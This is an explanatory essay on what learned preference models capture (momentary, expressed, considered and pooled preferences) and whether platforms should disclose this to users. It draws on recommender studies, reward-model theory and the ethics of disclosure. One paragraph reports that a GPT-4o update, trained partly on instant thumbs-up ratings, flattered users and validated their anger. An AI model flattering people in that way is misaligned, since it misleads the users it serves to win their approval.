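# Telling users what a learned preference model represents

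## Preference models and the versions of a preference they can capture

A preference model is the part of a computer system that learns from data to predict or score what a person wants. Video platforms use preference models to choose the next clip, shops use them to order search results, and chatbot companies use them in training to decide which of two answers counts as better. Most of the data are recorded actions, such as clicks, watch time or ratings, from which the system infers preferences. These actions, called behavioural signals, also measure engagement, which is how much a person uses or reacts to a service.

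A preference model's high score for a video can mean several things, and users rarely hear which. It may mean that the user will watch the video if it appears, that she has asked for videos like it, or that she would be glad an hour later to have seen it. The system may also have little data on her and base the score on people with similar histories who watched the video.

### What goes in, what the system learns, what comes out

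*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the goal of a recommender as building a preference model from information about a person and using it to predict what that person will like. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, built one that is simple enough to write out. Film ratings go in, scaled from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), and every film carries tags such as "science fiction". For each tag the system learns one weight:

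weight of a tag = mean of the user's ratings for films with that tag − neutral rating

The neutral rating is set at 0, so someone who rated three science-fiction films −0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 gets a weight of −0.3 for science fiction, the average of her ratings. If the film she liked was the only one about space exploration, the pair "science fiction and space exploration" gets its own weight. This is the rating for the pair minus the weight already given to science fiction, or 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The model now represents a pattern that most people would recognise, a dislike of science fiction with an exception for space. It then ranks the films she has not yet rated.

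Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that a common way to represent a user is an embedding, a list of numbers that places her in an abstract space where the system can compare her position with those of the items. The numbers have no labels, so even a developer who prints the list cannot tell from it that she dislikes science fiction.

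An assistant with memory keeps notes from earlier conversations with a user (that she is vegetarian, say, or likes short answers). It adds the relevant notes to the text that the language model receives with her next question, and the model generates an answer adjusted to her. Radlinski and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for recommenders, with one component writing a short summary of a person's tastes and another ranking items from that summary alone. Writing the notes in plain language makes disclosure easier, but the notes are only part of the preference model. How much a note changes an answer depends on the language model, and the notes don't show that effect.

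A chatbot tuned on human ratings is a different case, because its preference model is used in training, before the user arrives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI hired 40 contractors ("labelers") to write sample answers and to rank alternative answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers the labelers would probably prefer. They then trained the chatbot to give answers that scored well, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

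The procedure produces one chatbot for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it fits the chatbot to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. Labelers who had produced no training data also preferred the new model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as those who had. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on the tastes of particular contractors, though a second group of hired labelers is a narrow test of what the public wants.

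### Four versions of a preference

A viewer of short videos watches gossip clips around midnight, usually to the end. Last month she marked several of them "not interested" because she would like fewer. If she thought on a Sunday afternoon about how she wants to spend that half-hour, she would choose language lessons. Her viewing, her feedback and her considered choice give at least three versions of her preference, and other people's choices supply a fourth.

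Suppose the platform uses the tag formula above and changes only the signal that it treats as a rating. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Meaning | Signal | Gossip | Language lessons | Top of her feed at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary preference | What a person chooses on the spot, as shown by behaviour | Her watch time | 0.8 | −0.4 | More gossip |
| Expressed preference | What a person says they want when asked or when using an explicit control | Her "not interested" taps | −1.0 | No score | Neither: recipes, football, whatever is left |
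| Considered preference | What a person would endorse on reflection | Her ratings in an unhurried review of the past week | −0.3 | 0.9 | Language lessons |
| Pooled preference | An aggregate of many people's choices, applied to an individual | Everyone's watch time | 0.5 | −0.6 | Gossip, plus celebrity interviews she has never opened |

The momentary version is the easiest to collect, and systems may also drift towards it because it is easier to predict. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are more predictable than deliberate choices because they are more frequent and more consistent across people, so training that rewards accurate prediction will favour them. The paper is a theoretical synthesis with no new data, so its argument is best read as a hypothesis about mechanism. *So, Tell Me What Users Want,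 What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) had already illustrated the error it warns of with a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A method that assumes people act on their true preferences, apart from some random noise, may infer that this person truly prefers to smoke.

Expressed preferences have the opposite weakness of being sparse. The viewer's taps are evidence only about gossip. She never asked for language lessons, so a model built on her requests has no basis for offering them. Expressed preferences can also change with how and when people are asked. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* cautions against treating a rating as one fixed quantity, because it varies with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and how long ago they watched the item.

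People can also use an explicit control without much thought. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of release because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Several other changes shipped at the same time, including one to user memory, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is an expressed preference by the definition above, but people give it seconds after reading, and it can reflect the same impulses as a click.

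Considered preferences are the hardest to capture because no log contains them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish them from stated preferences because people cannot simply report them on demand, but form them over time by weighing their goals and values against what the feed shows. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) discusses a related idea, the meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, our viewer would rather not want gossip at midnight.

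Any measure of considered preferences is a proxy and open to dispute. Lyngs and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue between executives at a fictional company. One proposes minimising the regret users report when they look back over a timeline of what they did. Another objects that it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires for the sake of an inferred ideal. A third doubts that regret is a good measure, because a person who had lived differently might have regretted that more. Both objections are hard to dismiss. A viewer who picks language lessons on Sunday may also be partly describing how she wants others to see her.

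The pooled version differs in kind from the other three because it combines one or more of them across many people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that any collaborative recommender combines signals such as upvotes and watch time across many users to decide how items rank for a different user. The result is pooled momentary preference, with some expressed preference mixed in. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues pooled the rankings that labelers gave when asked. Other people's choices matter most when a user has little history of her own. Our viewer has opened only two language lessons, so if most people abandon such lessons within seconds, the recommender will rank them lower in her feed before she has had much chance to show that she is different. Pooling could also work in her favour if many people who watch gossip late at night also take up languages.

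The versions of a preference also differ in real data. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the interests that users of a mobile news app had selected with the articles they opened over six months. Among the 698 users whose records allowed the comparison, the selected interests matched the clicks better than chance but included only some of the categories people opened most. Neither record can replace the other, and a click in these logs shows only that someone opened an article, not how much of it they read.

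Barua and colleagues went further with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people, while they scroll, to say what they want more or less of, and then adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day trial with 15 participants, 49.3% of the content in Compass users' feeds was content they wanted to see, against 20.3% for a comparison group who had to set and apply their preferences unprompted. Some of that gap arises because Compass inserts matching clips directly. But Compass users also spent 58.7% of their watch time on the wanted content, more than its share of the feed. The trial was very small, but it suggests that what people watch depends heavily on what the feed shows them, and that our viewer's midnight record partly reflects a feed with no lessons in it.

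### Five levels of disclosure

"Transparency" is too loose a word for what a platform might tell this viewer. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven definitions in use, from disclosing how a company collects data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system. For preference models it helps to separate five levels, each with a sentence the platform could show her:

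1. **That a model exists.** "Software predicts what you want to watch and orders this feed accordingly."
2. **What data it uses.** "The predictions draw on how long you watch each clip, the time of day and the clips you mark 'not interested'."
3. **What it has inferred.** "Your profile has a high score for celebrity gossip after 11 p.m. and a low score for language lessons."
4. **What it was trained to predict, and so which version of a preference it captures.** "These scores estimate how long you will watch, which may differ from what you have asked for or would choose on reflection."
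5. **How sure it is.** "The gossip score rests on about 400 clips and the lessons score on two, so the second could easily be wrong."

A platform can provide level 3 without level 4. The label "Interested in celebrity gossip" reads the same whether the system learned it from our viewer's watch time, a box she ticked or her neighbours' habits. Level 2 can also mislead without level 4. When the viewer reads that the data include her "not interested" taps, she concludes that the platform is honouring her request. But if the model is trained to predict watch time, it may use the taps only to help predict how long she will stay.

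All five levels concern the model as a whole, whereas most explanations users see concern a single item, such as "because you watched this interview". Balog and colleagues drew this contrast when they shifted from explaining recommended items to explaining the user's preferences in general. They also distinguished transparency, an honest account of how the system selects items, from justification, a plausible reason that may have no connection to the algorithm. A faithful description of a model, like a transparent explanation, matches what drives the model's outputs. "Because you watched this interview" can be faithful without explaining why the viewer never sees language lessons.

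A good disclosure should produce calibrated trust, meaning that users' willingness to rely on a system matches how reliable it is for the task. Companies often hope disclosure will increase trust, but it should sometimes lower it. The platform's model may be excellent at predicting what our viewer will watch at midnight but useless for finding what she would choose on Sunday. If she relies on it for the second purpose, she trusts it too much. Mei and colleagues similarly argue that users should be able to decide for themselves whether a system deserves trust, and they warn that explanations with no causal link to a system's behaviour could lead users to trust systems that don't deserve it.

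### User models built for inspection

The idea of showing people a computer's model of them predates the modern feed. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) argued that because people vary so much, designers needed models of individual users rather than one typical user. Once software held a separate model of each person, that person could reasonably ask to see it.

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, did more than most to make it possible for people to inspect the models that software builds of them. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) described software for building user models that the people modelled could view and check. Kay tried it in a set of coaching systems for a text editor and in a film adviser. In 1996 she applied the word "scrutable" to such models. *Learner Control* (Kay, 2001) explained that in scrutable teaching software, the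 learner can see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions about the learner. The term has since broadened to mean that the person modelled can inspect and correct the model. Kay's reasons for opening the model included people's right to control information about themselves and their chance to catch mistakes. She added that programmers would take more care if they knew the learner would look at the model.

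*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) applies the idea to preferences with the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it picked a story about a film. Jane should be able to find the part of her model that covers such films and see that its value came from ratings she gave or from films she ordered online. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports an early test of Tutor3, a scrutable teaching system. Participants could generally understand how the material had adapted to them and how to change it, but the test also found serious obstacles to helping them do this.

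Two things have changed since Kay's models. Those models had named parts that a reader could look up, but an embedding has none. Also, a learner who finds "has not mastered fractions" in her model can take a test to check it, but our viewer has no such test for "likes gossip". That label fits her at midnight but not on Sundays, and she cannot sensibly correct it until she knows which of the two it is describing. Should the platform have to tell her? If so, how can it describe unnamed numbers in words that she will understand and that accurately describe what drives her feed?

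## Why behaviour does not show which preference has been learned

A platform can't tell our viewer which version of her preference its model captures unless someone there knows. The engineers know they trained the model to predict her watch time, but they don't know whether that time reflects how she wanted to spend the evening or a failure to put the phone down. Collecting more watch-time data may not help them find out.

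### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so advertising revenue cannot explain anything that goes wrong. The platform can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit from that time.

The user in the model has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate side, which looks ahead. She goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities govern the session:

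- **v** is the average value of an item to her deliberate side while she still wants to be there.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes, such as sleep.
- **q**, the span, is the probability after each item that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- **p** is the probability that an item sets off her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of one more potato chip.

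A session then has two phases. In the first she still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. In the second phase she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to set off her impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she gains nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the two phases gives:

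expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her deliberate side also decides whether to open the app. If the first formula is negative, she does not open it, and both utility and session length are zero.

Two invented cases, both with W = 1, show why the platform is stuck.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive continuation, p | 0 | 5/6 |
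| Span, q | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value per item, v | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Items she wanted | 10 | 5 |
| Items watched on impulse | 0 | 5 |
| **Average session length** | **10** | **10** |
| **Expected utility** | 5 − 0 = **5** | 5.5 − 5 = **0.5** |

The user in case B gets better items than the user in case A, but spends half her session wishing she had stopped. A platform that judges by average session length would conclude that it serves both users equally well.

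The full record of sessions would distinguish these two users, since session lengths vary somewhat more in case A, but this method does not work in general because swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Take someone who opens the app for a single message from a friend, worth 10.5 to her, and then scrolls on impulse through nine more items on average (p = 0.9, q = 0). Her session lengths have exactly the same distribution as those in case A, and her utility is 0.5.

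The confusion does more harm once the platform starts to optimise. Suppose it begins with the content of case B but without the impulsive pull, so that p = 0. Sessions last 5 items and are worth 5.5. The platform tries clips that are harder to stop watching, sees sessions lengthen and keeps the change. By the time p reaches 5/6, sessions have doubled in length and lost nine-tenths of their value. If p rises above about 0.846, the expected utility turns negative and the user quits. In the platform's records, engagement would climb steadily to about 10.5 items a session and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is what happens when a heavy user suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

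Engagement can be a good guide to utility. If the platform finds clips that are more valuable to a user and hold her considered interest for longer, session length and utility rise together. But session length can also rise without utility, and impulse is not the only cause. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching because it is slow to reach the point, when one short video would have served her better.

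The model is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real users. It treats the deliberate side's view as what the user really wants, which someone who values reading gossip at midnight could reasonably reject. It also assumes that users correctly foresee their own lapses. Someone who underestimates them would keep opening an app that leaves her worse off, so even continued use would not show that she benefits. But the central result doesn't depend on which side of the user is right. It requires only that two people with the same recorded behaviour could want different things.

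### Scores that describe nobody

Pooling adds a second source of ambiguity. Reward models for chatbots usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score u and assumes that

probability of preferring a short answer to a long one = e^u(short) / (e^u(short) + e^u(long))

Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones. The model fits these data best when it scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That difference describes a person who leans slightly towards short answers and picks them six times in ten. But each of these raters picks the same length every time, which no finite difference in scores can describe. If the developers then train a chatbot to maximise its score, it will give short answers to everyone, including the 40% who dislike them.

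*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's inputs. In the example above, the hidden context is who did the rating. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on feedback affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

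Under Borda count, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the example also includes a third format, bullet points. The 60% group ranks short answers first, long answers second and bullet points last. The 40% group ranks long answers first, bullet points second and short answers last. If raters compare every pair equally often, short answers win 60% of their comparisons. Long answers win 70%, because they lose to short ones 60% of the time but always beat bullet points. The model now scores long answers above short ones, although no rater's preferences have changed and a majority still prefers short. A reward score therefore depends partly on which other options the developers included.

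Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, who find it annoying. Mentioning it is then worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed procedure can always recover which option is better on average.

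They also identify conditions under which the problem is mild. If the hidden factors amount to random noise that affects every option in the same way, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value. This may describe tired raters who make occasional slips, but it doesn't describe raters who disagree because they have different incomes or values.

Hidden context can also arise within one person. If a platform leaves the time of day out of its model, the model merges our viewer's choices at midnight and on Sunday afternoon as it would merge the votes of two raters. If she chooses gossip over lessons 60% of the time overall, the model would again learn a difference of 0.41. That result could mean that she mildly prefers gossip all week, or that she wants it only at night and never at weekends.

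A preference model's scores can at least show that its training data conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. When they trained a separate model on each half, the visible text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the halves and left out which question the raters had answered, this fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict even though no one had labelled it.

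The fifth level of disclosure tells users how uncertain the model's predictions are. A prediction may be uncertain because the model has data on only two language lessons, or because people disagree about those lessons. More data will resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Telling users "We are not sure yet" would therefore be misleading if the uncertainty comes from disagreement among them.

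### Clicks against answers

One test of how much these versions differ in practice is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, chosen largely by predicting engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

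Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking appears to have captured users' momentary preferences while doing little to satisfy the ones they expressed.

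These effects are small, and the overall figure favours engagement. Describing the feed as "Tweets you like" would have been roughly true overall but misleading about its political tweets. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they answered questions about every tweet when they would normally have scrolled past many of them. The chronological feed doesn't purely reflect deliberate choice either, because the algorithm influences whom people follow.

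Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets they said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Expressed preferences may therefore avoid some of the faults of clicks but still fall short of what a person would endorse on reflection. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). They traced the mismatch between feeds and users' professed values to tensions in how people engage.

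Asking people after the fact does not show what would happen if a recommender were trained on a different target from the start. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two news article recommenders with different targets. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 article posts, indicated which articles they would read now or save for later, and rated how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the "ideal" ratings.

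In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts. The system then recommended one of the ten articles they had not seen, based on their predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference, or a random choice. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions would have led to different recommendations. Everyone could accept the recommended article or take a random one, but they all read the recommended article later, whichever they chose.

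| Outcome | Fitted to actual preference | Fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The first recommender got more clicks, and its readers liked their articles more. But readers of the "ideal" articles felt better off and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

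For disclosure, the most useful feature of the experiment is that both recommenders took in the same kind of information. A notice saying "we use the articles you choose to read or save" would have been true of both, so a reader could not have learned from it whether she would get celebrity scandal or personal finance tips. The recommenders differed in what the researchers had trained them to predict. The benefits are less certain, since they rest on one article, read once, with readers judging for themselves whether they were better off. Some may have felt they ought to say that the worthy article was good for them.

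### Asking people is not a complete answer

A recent experiment with AI agents complicates any conclusion from these results that systems should rely on what people say instead of what they do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Real money depended on the results. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, and another received only that person's written instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

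The agent given the person's past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given the person's written instructions was right 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so neither source added much. Two well-chosen past choices predicted as well as the written instructions. The problem seems to be how people write instructions, because an agent was right 73% of the time when it followed instructions that Claude wrote after looking at the person's choices.

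The test somewhat favours behaviour because it scores each agent on how well it predicts further behaviour, so it could not have shown that people's instructions described how they would rather choose. Lotteries also involve little of the temptation that makes our viewer's nights differ from her Sundays. The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that people find it hard to put their own choices into words. It does not show that watch time is a good measure of what they want.

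When participants chose which agent should act for them, only 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance. When an agent received both the choices and the instructions and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Someone who writes instructions for an assistant that also remembers her past choices therefore cannot know which it will follow unless somebody tells her.

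People also change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many years of life they would gain and how many children depended on them. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session with the details reordered. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated questions changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Changes were more common when the considerations were balanced than when nearly everything favoured one patient.

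Participants sometimes changed their answers to the same question, even though these preferences were far more deliberate than those behind idle scrolling. This limits how accurate any model can be, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question will sometimes be wrong about a person who doesn't. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were stable in both. For the people who shifted, predictions mostly got worse as more time passed after training.

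Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the ones to learn from, or they may have grown tired, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, and that researchers would need to ask people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a couple of weeks, so the exact rates may not carry over to doctors or to longer periods, but a reversal would still be hard to interpret.

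### What a designer can truthfully say

A designer whose model predicts watch time can truthfully tell a viewer "this is what you are likely to watch". This claim is modest and easy to check, though strictly it should add "on this app, given what we usually show you". The designer can seldom justify saying "this is what you like". "Like" is also ambiguous, since readers in Khambatta's study liked one set of articles more but felt better off for reading the other.

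Stronger statements need other data, and each kind of data supports a different sentence.

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Her watch time | "You are likely to watch this." |
| Other people's watch time | "People with a history like yours often watch this." |
| Hired raters' comparisons | "Our raters chose answers like this more often than the alternatives." |
| Her use of explicit controls | "You asked for fewer clips like this." |
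| Her ratings a day later | "Looking back, you usually say that clips like this were worth your time." |

Even explicit controls need careful interpretation, because users sometimes press them, or click on things, just to steer the algorithm. The timing of ratings also matters. An instant thumbs-up, like those that probably encouraged ChatGPT's flattery, can reflect an impulse that could have faded if the user had been asked later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that some platforms already ask people about their last session when they next open the app.

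Surveys would distinguish the two cases in the table of Kleinberg and colleagues' quantities. If asked how many items she had wanted to watch, the user would say 10 in case A and 5 in case B. Ratings of whole sessions would also distinguish the cases, because a 20-item session is worth 10 to the user in case A but leaves her worse off by about 0.8 on average in case B. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the gap between wanted and actual use, because a platform could close it by driving everyone away. They see surveys mainly as a check on whether engagement can be trusted for a given kind of content.

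Platforms can get some of this information without asking users. If sessions grow longer while fewer people open the app, the content may be hard to stop watching but not worth much to them. If users tend to leave as soon as a reminder to take a break appears, they were probably ready to go. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing viewing before and after a platform turns on autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. If viewing of celebrity gossip jumps and viewing of science videos hardly changes, impulse probably accounts for more of the gossip viewing than of the science viewing. These inferences still depend on assumptions about how a break or autoplay affects people, so they give a designer reason for suspicion but don't justify telling our viewer what she really wants.

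Companies have some commercial reason to collect better evidence. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual items was associated with long-term user retention. Other survey questions showed no such link, and there was no clear public evidence either way.

Even a good survey reaches few people, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that platforms have orders of magnitude less survey data than engagement data. A platform that wants to rank every clip by how viewers would rate it in a survey therefore has to predict most of the answers from behaviour. If our viewer has never filled in a survey, "we think you would find this worth your time" means that other people who watched similar things said they were worth their time, and an honest label would include that.

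## Arguments for and against a duty to tell users

Suppose the platform's engineers know exactly what their data support, namely the sentence "You are likely to watch this." Do they owe our viewer that sentence? The question is a moral one, whatever the law requires, and the answer may differ for three forms that the duty could take:

- **Publish.** The platform describes its models where anyone can read about them: "We rank clips by how long we expect people to watch."
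- **Answer.** When the viewer asks why she sees so much gossip, the platform tells her what her profile contains and what its scores predict.
- **Notify.** The platform tells her this unprompted, perhaps in a line at the top of her feed.

Publishing a help page is the easiest option, but few users are likely to read it. Answering users' questions helps people who already suspect something. Our viewer believes her "not interested" taps are working, so she doesn't think to ask, and only a notice would reach her.

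Philosophers make a similar distinction in the debate over nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices without removing any. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) credits Luc Bovens with separating type transparency, where a government announces that it will use a certain kind of technique, from token transparency, which concerns each particular use. Bovens thinks the announcement is not enough, arguing that subliminal messages would be no more acceptable if a government openly admitted to using them.

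Some premises on each side of the debate are moral, and others are empirical, meaning that a study could refute them.

### Honesty

Imagine that the platform has a page with the heading "Your interests", where the viewer finds the entry "celebrity gossip".

1. The viewer will read the entry as a claim about what she cares about. (Empirical)
2. The platform has evidence only of how long she watches.
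3. It is dishonest to make a claim about someone that goes beyond the evidence when plainer words would be accurate.

Therefore the platform should say what its scores predict.

Mei and colleagues hold a version of this view. They define honest information about an AI system as true, as comprehensive as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. A platform could reply that "your interests" is a stock phrase that nobody reads as a judgment of their character. That may be right, and a survey could test it. But the platform could easily rename the page "Clips you tend to watch", so it would gain little from being right.

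The argument is more about what a platform says than whether it must say anything. A platform with no "Your interests" page makes no false claim there. But a platform is dishonest if it stays silent about a false belief it encouraged. If the model uses a viewer's "not interested" taps mainly to predict watch time, the platform has misled her and owes her a notice even though she hasn't asked.

### Autonomy and consent

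1. People are entitled to decide which influences they accept over how they spend their time.
2. The order of a feed influences what the viewer watches. (Empirical)
3. If the platform tells her which of her preferences the feed serves, she will understand. (Empirical)
4. Her trust will then be better calibrated. (Empirical)

Therefore the platform should tell her before or while it influences her.

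Critics of nudging make a similar argument. Defenders answer that people can easily go against a nudge. According to Ivanković and Engelen, the critics respond that people can't resist an influence they haven't noticed. Our viewer can easily scroll past gossip, but she has little reason to distrust the feed's choices while she thinks they reflect what she asked for.

A platform might object that the viewer consented when she accepted its terms. The philosophical paper *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* examines the principle that someone who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information. If the principle is true, the platform doesn't violate the viewer's privacy by concluding from her viewing history that she will watch gossip. But this wouldn't give the platform permission to secretly use that conclusion to steer her.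 Her consent may also be weak. Mei and colleagues note that people sometimes accept privacy policies because they have no alternative, and that a notice can leave them falsely believing they are in control.

The empirical premises require a lot of the viewer. She has to read the notice, understand that how long she watches something may not reflect how much she wants it, and then trust the feed less for one purpose without giving up on it for another. She also needs a way to act on what she learns. A switch to a second feed, placed beside the notice, would give her an option other than putting up with the current feed or leaving.

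### Contestability

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, start from a person's interest in how others see her.

1. People have a legitimate interest in their privacy, reputation and identity, and so in the conclusions that others draw about them.
2. Companies now draw conclusions from large datasets that people cannot predict, understand or refute. (Empirical)
3. Nobody can challenge a conclusion without knowing that it exists and what it rests on.

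Therefore a company should justify such conclusions in advance and let people challenge them afterwards.

In its justification, the company would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Our viewer could then ask why her midnight viewing is a fair basis for describing her interests. If she asked about accuracy, the platform would have to say what it measured accuracy against. A meaningful answer about reliability therefore has to include what the model was trained to predict, although Wachter and Mittelstadt do not list that as a separate requirement.

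The proposal would probably not help her much, because it covers only "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision. An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, a test taken from European data protection law. A taste for gossip would rarely qualify, but an illness or sexual orientation that the platform inferred from the same viewing history could.

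Wachter's concern is broader than this threshold. In *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*, a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, she lists newsfeeds with hiring, loans and insurance among the things algorithms decide. A defender of a wider duty could add that thousands of small rankings a year may affect a life as much as one refused loan, and that a test for significant decisions might not cover this cumulative effect. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets and freedom of expression.

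### Error correction

A different argument starts from the usefulness of the model.

1. A system that learns a person's goals by watching her will get some of them wrong. (Empirical)
2. She knows her goals better than the system does. (Empirical)
3. If she can see what the system has learned, she will spot the gaps and correct them faster. (Empirical)
4. The system will change when she corrects it. (Empirical)

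Therefore the system should show her what it has learned.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, make this case for robots that try to infer a person's reward function, which is the weight she gives each feature of an outcome. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to load a dishwasher. After ten demonstrations with plates, it has learned that she values speed but not that she wants the glasses kept apart. She can't tell what it is missing, so she might show it ten more plates. If the robot reports a high weight for speed and none for breakage, she will show it how to load a glass. This two-way process, in which the person teaches the system her goals and the system reports back what it has learned, gets its name from Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023).

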